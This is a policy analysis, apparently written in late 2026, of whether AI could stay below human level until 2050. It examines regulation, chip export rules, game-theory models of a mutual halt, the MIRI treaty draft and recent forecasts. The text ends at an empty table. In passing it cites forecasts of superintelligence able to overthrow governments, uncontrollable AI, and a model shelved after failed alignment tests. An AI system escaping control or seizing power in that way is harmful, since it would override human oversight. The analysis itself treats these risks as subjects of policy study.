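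The American halt in nuclear construction was hard to reverse. Public protest defeated an attempt to relax the rules for slightly radioactive waste. A simpler licensing process in the 1990s backfired because builders needed extra approvals whenever they departed from the licensed design. Suppliers had also left the business, and workers had lost the necessary skills. Construction resumed after about 30 years with two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which cost about $35 billion.

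Even so, American nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990, as utilities finished reactors they had already ordered, and has been roughly flat since 2006. China produced 62 per cent as much nuclear electricity as the United States in 2025, and at its present rate of construction it may have more capacity within a decade. American rules held back the country's nuclear industry for decades, but the technology kept improving elsewhere.

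Something similar happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 its member states have been able to ban farmers from growing even approved varieties. European farmers grow almost no modified crops except one insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But they feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soya, and companies elsewhere have continued to develop new modified crops.

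### Restrictions on AI in late 2026

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly.

Local voters have already acted against data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states on 3 November. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that all but one of the votes went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of the power of Amazon's largest site in Indiana, and five banned all data centres.

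These votes cover a tiny share of the country's more than 19,000 towns and cities, and developers can look for places that want the tax revenue. A state-wide ban would be harder to avoid, and in an October poll 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary one. But people who oppose data centres don't always oppose AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger about electricity bills and pollution. A company that paid for its own clean power might win over some of these voters, even if they still disliked its product.

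The broadest attempt to stop development is a lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed in a San Francisco court on 12 November. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups are asking a judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could one day destroy humanity. If they won, the order would bind the makers of the best current models all at once.

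A judge is unlikely to grant such a broad order, and the companies would certainly appeal. Congress could also pass a law that protects them from such suits, but it may now be more inclined to add rules. Swenson notes that the Democrats, who won back Congress in November, stress the need to regulate AI. President Trump has mostly left safety to the companies, though he has said he is open to more safeguards.

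The federal government has been more willing to restrict foreign developers. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries, and a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, since 19 November a data centre has needed a licence to use such chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies.

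This rule limits who gets the chips, not how many TSMC makes, so a chip that a Chinese company can't rent may go to an American one instead. BIS (2026) describes the purpose as protecting national security while promoting American technology abroad. Export rules like this could slow China considerably while barely changing when the first human-level AI arrives.

### Whether development would move abroad

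The usual objection to national rules is that they only move AI development abroad. This is a serious problem for most countries. If France banned large training runs, its researchers could work in London or California, and French companies could buy access to the finished models over the internet. A strict rule in one small country would hardly affect AI progress worldwide.

The United States is different, because the companies with the best models are American. The government also has a lot of power over the chips, since Nvidia designs most of them and the factories that make them depend on American technology. If an American company tried to avoid domestic rules by building data centres in Malaysia, the government could block the export of chips. But under the November rule, a qualifying American company can send them there. To prevent this, the government would have to change its export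 rules as well as its domestic ones.

China would be the hardest country to restrain. Its best models are only months behind the leaders', and it has its own researchers, data centres and chip industry. Suppose human-level AI is six years away at the leaders' present pace. American rules stop every American company, but a Chinese developer that is a year behind continues at half that pace. It has seven years' worth of progress to make, so human-level AI arrives in 14 years instead of six. To delay it for 30 years, export rules and other obstacles would have to hold the Chinese developer to less than a quarter of the leaders' present pace.

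They might manage that for a while, but China could be mass-producing its own EUV machines by the second half of the 2030s, and better algorithms would let it do more with the chips it had.

China might adopt strict rules for reasons of its own, particularly after an accident. But countries often react to the same accident in different ways. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, Germany decided to phase out nuclear power and 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected bringing it back, while China added safety features and kept building reactors. Even a frightening AI accident might therefore stop development in some countries and only change how others do it.

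### How long separate rules could hold AI back

Local refusals would probably delay AI companies by months, or by a few years if they spread to whole states. Strict American rules could delay human-level AI by about a decade if export controls also slowed China. A halt in the United States alone could last much longer, as it did with nuclear power, but a single developer elsewhere could still bring AI to human level.

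For regulation to hold AI below human level for several decades, the United States and China would both have to keep strict rules, and any other country able to train a leading model would have to do the same or go without the chips. Regulators would also have to keep tightening the rules as better algorithms reduced the compute required. Each government might do this for its own reasons, but it is very unlikely that all of them would continue for decades when each could gain so much by relaxing its rules first.

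## An agreement to stop

The United States and China are more likely to hold back from human-level AI if each can count on the other to do the same. Coordinated restraint is an agreement among the main developers or states not to build AI beyond some level. Whether they would make and keep such an agreement depends largely on how dangerous they think superhuman AI is.

### Two games

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, describes the race as a game in which each of two sides either builds superintelligence or stops. If both stop, nothing changes and each scores 0. A side that builds alone wins the race, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's AI may turn out to be uncontrollable, which would be a disaster for both sides.

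Suppose that winning is worth 10 points, losing to the rival costs 10, and a disaster costs 90. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, a side that builds alone scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average. Our score comes first in each cell:

| 5% chance of disaster | They stop | They race |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| We race | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and lose 4.5 points each, although each would do better if both stopped.

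Now suppose that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent:

| 20% chance of disaster | They stop | They race |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| We race | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. We would rather stop if they stop, because even winning the race is now too dangerous, but we lose less by racing if they race. An agreement can last, since neither side gains by breaking it first, but each has to trust the other enough. With these numbers, we should stop if we think there is more than a 44 per cent chance that they will. If the chance of disaster were 50 per cent, that threshold would fall to 11 per cent.

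The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the danger cancels out the value of winning alone. If a disaster is *D* times as bad as winning is good, this happens when the chance of disaster reaches 1/(1 + *D*). This threshold is 10 per cent in the example, where *D* is 9, and would be 1 per cent if *D* were 99. A reader of the post replied that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age. A leader who for that reason valued winning as much as they feared disaster would have a *D* of 1, and would keep racing until the chance of disaster reached 50 per cent.

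An agreement to stop requires both sides to be worried. If we put the danger at 20 per cent and the other side puts it at 5 per cent, they will race whatever we do, and our best response is to race as well.

### What changes the odds of restraint

The incentive to stop also depends on whether two projects are more dangerous than one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) assumes that each side gets a benefit of 1 from letting AI improve itself, and that each project causes an expected harm of *r* to each side. If the harms add up, *r* = 3/4 produces a prisoner's dilemma. At *r* = 3/2, each side should stop even if the other continues, because its own project does it more harm than good. But if a second project adds no danger, *r* = 3/2 produces an assurance game.

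Conitzer compares that game to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Once one has lit a candle, the other might as well light one too. He thinks they would get into this situation mainly out of habit, because small candles had never caused a fire. AI companies may likewise expect one another to push ahead because they always have.

Agreement is harder when one rival is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that a pause removes it. In one version of their model, the winner takes everything and the side that is ahead usually wins. By their formulas, two evenly matched rivals will each pause if the other does, provided that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it will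 pause readily, but the other will do so only if a catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. China is currently behind, so it might need more persuading or more compensation.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, found a similar switch between the two games. When countries in its model could choose again each year, restraint became easier if slower development paid well. This is encouraging, since AI below human level already earns a lot of money. The paper adds that countries can punish cheating only if they can detect it.

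Both models give more support to a delay than to a plateau. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will eventually build human-level AI, and in Roussel's model a pause ends with one side winning safely. Neither model accounts for what would be lost by giving up the technology for good.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating even for a country that cares only about its own survival. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a country about to lose the race has a reason to start a war before its rival succeeds.

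Roussel and colleagues think fear of AI is rising enough to make a pause plausible. They point to the 28 countries that signed a declaration about catastrophic AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and to the safety institutes that governments then set up. But these are weak evidence of what leaders would give up, because a government can fund a safety institute and still think losing the AI race is the greater danger.

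### What an agreement would need

An agreement needs a limit that both sides can measure, a way to check compliance, and penalties. The penalties can be milder if the checks are more reliable. In the first table, a side that breaks the agreement gains 5 points. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed 10 points, which is the value of winning the race. If they have a 90 per cent chance, 5.6 points is enough.

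Most proposals limit training compute, because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips that come from very few factories. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft, based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has published one of the most detailed proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set three levels:

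| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the draft would ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. People could keep using current AI but not train another model like it. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the compute that the draft allows for a new model.

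The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the level that is banned, so a small hidden cluster could do little harm at first.

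Governments would have to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to monitored sites, and might later rely on tamper-resistant devices in the chips to distinguish training from ordinary use.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and each could also check on the other independently. Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a forbidden project. Nearly every country would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

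### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan has large drawbacks. It would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. They reply that racing is worse, even for freedom, because the first superintelligence might give ten people or fewer unrivalled power. This is a good reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but if AI would level off anyway, people would have accepted the inspections for little benefit.

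The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed an earlier call for a ban, arguing that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage. A treaty that also binds China avoids this problem, unless China cheats without anyone noticing.

Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as leaders become more worried. But a gradual start gives developers time to spread chips and improve algorithms, which makes compliance with the final agreement harder to check.

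### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Like a licensing threshold, a fixed cap on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute under the cap grows 243-fold (3<sup>5</sup>) in five years. To keep new models at the same level, governments would by then have to lower the cap from 10<sup>24</sup> operations to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is below the draft's threshold for monitoring.

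The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too, from 16 H100s to a fifteenth of one. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would have to start monitoring home computers before the five years ended. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.

Secret projects would also get easier to hide. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train. At the speed assumed above, training it in six months would take about 127,000 H100s. With cooling, they would use roughly 180 megawatts, which inspectors could hardly miss. After five years of threefold annual gains, the project would need about 520 chips and less than a megawatt, and could fit in an ordinary office building.

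But the threefold gains would probably not continue under a cap, because researchers need large training runs to find and test better algorithms. In the simple equation that links research effort to progress, algorithms become only 6.5 times as efficient in five years if research effort stops growing. The cap would then have to fall only to about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which would be much easier to enforce.

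Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. This might be practical because, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Even if a tenth of today's research effort continued despite the ban, the same equation implies that algorithms would be only about 4.3 times as efficient after 30 years.

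This estimate leaves out sudden breakthroughs. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. The estimate also leaves out AI research done by AI. Scher and colleagues warn that a halt has to begin before AI can do much of this research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. OpenAI's agents already finish many short research tasks without help, so the draft may soon be out of date.

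### Overhang and the end of a halt

Overhang is unused capacity, such as chips, algorithms or data, that builds up during a halt and allows a fast jump when the halt ends. Suppose governments halt large training runs for ten years, but factories keep making chips to run existing models. If the stock of chips grows 1.5-fold a year, it will be 58 times as large at the end. If research effort stays constant, algorithms will be 12 times as efficient. Developers could then use about 700 times as much effective compute as before the halt.

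If effective compute now grows 15-fold a year, a 700-fold increase is about 2.4 years of progress, and developers might make most of that progress within months. The ten-year halt would delay human-level AI by seven to eight years, and the jump afterwards would leave little time to notice problems.

A ban on research and a limit on making chips would each reduce the overhang. The MIRI draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that broke the agreement could therefore move quickly. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

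Scher and colleagues would lift the draft's restrictions once researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Agreeing on such conditions could be difficult. In October 2026, a working group that included Conitzer tried to list the conditions for letting AI improve itself. Members' suggestions ranged from fixing computer security to making sure that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

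Progress on safety would also weaken the agreement. If both sides came to believe that the chance of disaster had fallen from 20 to 5 per cent, they would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. A halt that rests on fear of AI is therefore likely to end if someone cheats or if researchers make AI safer. It could still last for decades, but a permanent halt would need some other motive, such as a moral objection to building superhuman machines at all.

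### Technologies that people have given up

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that societies often forgo valuable technologies. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. She also points out that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

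Human reproductive cloning is one of the clearest successes. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Dozens of countries ban it, though the United States has no federal ban and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning was not binding. But few people want a clone, and a country that allowed cloning would gain no power over its rivals.

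Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other team announced an edited baby in the next seven years, although several American start-ups began working towards one in 2025. The restraint survived one violation because editing two embryos didn't make the next attempt much easier. By contrast, a single team that built human-level AI could copy it thousands of times.

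The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without inspections. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned a whole class of weapons, but it gave nobody the power to check laboratories. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

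Large data centres are easier to find than biological weapons laboratories, which can look like vaccine factories. This advantage would shrink as training needed fewer chips. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for well over a decade, even though it had many employees who could have exposed it.

The usual reply to Grace is that none of these technologies was as valuable as AI, which could earn trillions of dollars a year and bring military power. Grace answers that AI likely to destroy its makers isn't valuable to them, however much they hope to earn. This is the same disagreement as between the two tables. The historical cases show that people can leave a technology alone when they think it is wrong, dangerous or not very useful. They are much weaker evidence that rivals would give up something each expected to make it rich and powerful.

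Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent. Almost every country has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them, even though they bring military power, and inspectors check civilian reactors for violations. But the treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and four others now have them too. A halt to AI would require the leading countries to accept the same limit as everyone else.

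### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments discussed AI safety repeatedly in the autumn of 2026 but did not agree on any limit to what developers may build. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, though France did not sign the appeal.

France then organised its own declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives a Canadian list of six governments and ten companies, and says others could still join. The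 United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

The developers who signed the Paris Call promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak. It is certainly too weak to stop AI, because a company could keep every promise in it and still build superintelligence.

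On 23 November António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify those risks. Inspectors would need such methods to enforce a halt, though he didn't ask for one.

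### Companies that pause alone

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to keep developing AI as fast as they can, but that executives with ties to OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic have called for slower progress. In September, executives signed an accord after a White House meeting. The accord, which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding", relies mainly on companies regulating themselves.

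Companies' promises to stop unilaterally have not lasted well. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited that decision in a public statement in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Such promises are fragile partly because, as in an assurance game, a company that stops while its rivals continue gives up its lead without removing the danger.

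Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. But the company went on developing more capable models, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Companies that tried to stop together could face legal trouble. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Congress could grant one, or set the limit by law so that companies would not have to agree on it among themselves,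 but neither step would bind developers in China.

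## How likely each path is

Official bodies have mostly described several possible futures for AI without saying how likely each one is. Independent forecasters give numbers, but usually for when AI will pass some milestone. Neither group directly estimates the chance of a plateau lasting decades.

### Official scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They are based on evidence up to October 2025, extrapolation of past trends and interviews with nine experts. The paper gives no probabilities, but concludes that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four, including a stall at about the level of 2025. As a precedent for a stall, it cites the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled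 off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound.

The stall scenario had AI levelling off at software tasks that take a person four hours, but by September 2026 the best models' horizon was already over 16 hours. The slowdown scenario, which put AI at two-day software tasks in mid-2030, also looks too cautious. Even if two days means 48 hours of work, a horizon that doubles every four months would get there in spring 2027. A stall could still begin later, at a higher level, as in Hobbs and colleagues' example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

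The experts disagreed widely. Most of what they expected for 2030 fitted the scenarios in which AI progress slows or continues, but some thought superintelligence by then was plausible, and others doubted that AI would match people within decades.

AI could still be below human level in 2030 without having plateaued. Even in the OECD's accelerating scenario, AI scores only four for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, on a five-point scale where five is roughly human level.

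*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five futures: two in which AI progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. GO-Science built them from six uncertainties, such as how quickly AI improves and how far countries cooperate. It didn't estimate how likely each future is, so two slow scenarios out of five do not mean a 40 per cent chance of a slowdown. GO-Science expects AI to keep improving until 2030, so progress doesn't stop even in its slowest scenario.

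In August 2026, the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, an outlook for European decision-makers, put the chance of a plateau over the next 36 months at 5 per cent, of progress at the recent pace at 50 per cent, and of faster progress at 45 per cent. The institute based these figures on four technical drivers, including new model designs and the reliability of AI agents.

The chance of a plateau lasting decades could be lower or higher than the 5 per cent. A three-year stall might end in the fourth year, and a lasting one might begin after 2029. The institute also left out regulation because it considers that a limit on the use of AI, not on its capability, which overlooks rules that limit training.

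In a longer-range forecast for 80,000 Hours in October 2026, Todd gave very rough odds of 40 per cent that AI will have transformative effects in the next few years, 30 per cent that it will do so later but before 2036, and 30 per cent for everything else. The last category includes both a plateau and transformative AI that arrives in 2036 or later. He based the split on trends in compute, algorithms and revenue, and said that it could easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, so the last category could be anywhere from 5 to 55 per cent.

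### Why forecasts moved in November

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, largely because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used that estimate to revise the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to do all white-collar work better than top experts.

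These dates come from several methods. Extending recent trends, such as AI's judgement about research and the share of Anthropic's work that it automates, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027 when limited to runs that matched METR's estimate. The methods agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same recent evidence from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong together.

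Other forecasts are similar. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development.

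Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind after watching AI's progress on verifiable tasks and considering what it implied for AI research (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). But he still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and cannot do all white-collar work (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). His forecast therefore depends on automated research supplying the missing abilities.

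Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks models will be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, AI research could speed up a great deal while AI remained poor at messy work.

The researcher Ege Erdil is also more cautious. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert at about 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it at more than 50 per cent. Erdil thinks full automation is about as likely to come after 2040 as before. Full automation is closer to human level than the AI Futures Project's milestones, which cover only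 research and office work.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to 18. This is a good reason to discount confident predictions of an imminent stall, but 18 months of rapid progress can't test a prediction about 2050.

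The AI Futures Project's own forecast dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier models had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little change and felt somewhat more confident. From METR's report less than three months later, they inferred an acceleration that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance.

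Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*) thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but if nobody slows development, he would be surprised not to see something close to such a researcher by the end of 2028.

Political forecasts deserve less trust than technical ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews an essay in which Kokotajlo tried to predict the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up, including his prediction that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but his political and cultural ones mostly didn't. The chances of strict regulation and of an agreement to stop are therefore especially uncertain.

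### Why a date doesn't give the chance of never

Few of these forecasters say how likely it is that AI will never reach human level. Suppose two people both have a median of 2040. One is certain that human-level AI will arrive eventually, and the other thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it never will. If each assumes a constant yearly chance of success as long as success is possible, their forecasts are:

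| Human-level AI by the end of | Certain to arrive eventually | 30% chance of never |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 21% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 81% | 67% |
| Ever | 100% | 70% |

The person who takes a permanent plateau seriously gives the higher chance of reaching human-level AI by 2030. Someone can therefore think human-level AI might never arrive, but expect it soon if it does.

It is probably too simple to assume that AI has the same chance of reaching human level each year. 80,000 Hours expects the yearly chance to fall substantially if AI can't do much AI research by about 2028 to 2032, because compute and the number of researchers can't keep growing at the present rate. A falling chance would make it more likely that AI reaches human level very late or never.

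Many of the forecasts also leave out deliberate restraint. Todd's split is for a world without a major pause, and the AI Futures Project and Christiano make similar assumptions. To get the overall chance of a plateau from their figures, we need to add the chance that people choose one.

### The paths compared

The following ratings are rough judgements about the evidence as of December 2026, not published forecasts. Each percentage in the duration column is the chance that the barrier alone would keep AI below human level until 2050. Any of these percentages could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

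| Path | What must be true | Strongest evidence for | Strongest evidence against | Likely duration | Would research feedback undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data on messy and physical work | Skills don't transfer from verifiable tasks, and nobody finds a way to learn as efficiently as people do | AI matched professionals on only 15.8% of freelance projects | That share had risen more than sixfold | Years to decades (5%) | Only if AI can discover new ways to learn |
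| Shortage of electricity or chips | Human level needs vastly more compute, and algorithms nearly stop improving | Chip production may grow only 20% a year from 2029 | The compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold every two years | 5–15 years (1%) | Mostly, by reducing the compute needed |
| Investment stops paying | Revenue stalls while human-level AI is still extremely expensive | OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months, and Anthropic's computing costs outgrew its revenue | Revenue from the leading models grew at a rate of 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026 | A few years to two decades (2%) | Largely, since idle chips could run AI researchers |
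| Research gets harder | Research effort stops growing, and AI adds little to it | Moore's law came to need 18 times as many researchers | Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, mostly because of AI | Decades or more if AI adds nothing (3%) | Yes, if AI can do enough of the research |
| Separate national rules | The United States and China both keep strict rules for decades | American reactor construction largely stopped for about 30 years | Other countries kept building reactors | About a decade, or longer if China also acts (3%) | Partly, by making rules easier to evade |
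| An agreement to stop | Both powers fear superhuman AI more than they want it, and can check on each other | Most countries have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons | Neither power has accepted a limit on training | Years, or decades if it also covers research (5%) | Yes, unless the agreement also stops AI from doing the research |

A lack of data on messy work and an agreement to stop are the barriers most likely to last. More money or chips might not solve the data problem, and an agreement could stop developers even if they had everything they needed. The other technical barriers are weaker because cheaper AI would help overcome all of them. Research could in theory become hard enough to hold AI back for centuries, but the estimated probability of this path is only 3 per cent because AI already seems to be speeding up research.

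### How the barriers combine

A plateau needs only one barrier to hold, so it can be much more likely than any single path to it. Suppose three barriers each have a 10 per cent chance of holding until 2050. If they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27 per cent. If they are fully correlated, so that they all hold or all fail, the chance is 10 per cent.

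The six percentages in the table combine to 18 per cent if the barriers are independent and 5 per cent if they overlap as much as possible. The technical barriers probably overlap a lot. For example, if AI stays poor at messy work, it will also attract fewer customers and be less help with open-ended research. One discovery about learning could therefore remove several barriers at once.

An agreement to stop depends on governments fearing superhuman AI, which is most likely when progress is fast and the technical barriers are failing. The total probability is therefore higher than it would be if all six barriers failed together.

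Barriers that are too weak on their own could also hold AI back together. Suppose human-level AI is six years away at the present pace. If either a funding crash or strict regulation cut the pace to a third, human-level AI would take 18 years and arrive in 2044. If both happened and their effects multiplied, the pace would fall to a ninth and the wait would be 54 years. Both would have to last the whole time, but a crash could make strict regulation easier to pass because AI companies would have less money for lobbying.

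Some paths make others less likely. A funding crash would relieve a shortage of chips, since fewer companies could afford to buy them. It might also make an agreement to stop less likely, because superhuman AI would no longer seem close.

Allowing for both overlap and combinations, the chance that AI is still below human level in 2050 is perhaps one in eight. Todd's split leads to a similar figure. Suppose that a third of his 30 per cent for other outcomes is AI that remains below human level in 2050. That gives 10 per cent if there is no major pause. If a major pause has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and one pause in four leaves AI below human level in 2050, the total is

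0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 25% = 13%.

The inputs are guesses, so this is only a check that the two estimates are compatible. Someone who agrees with Erdil should give a higher figure. If the median date for full automation is 2040 and its chance of arriving is the same each year, there is still a 30 per cent chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2050.

### What should change the estimate

Some observations over the next few years would favour one path over another:

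| Path | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
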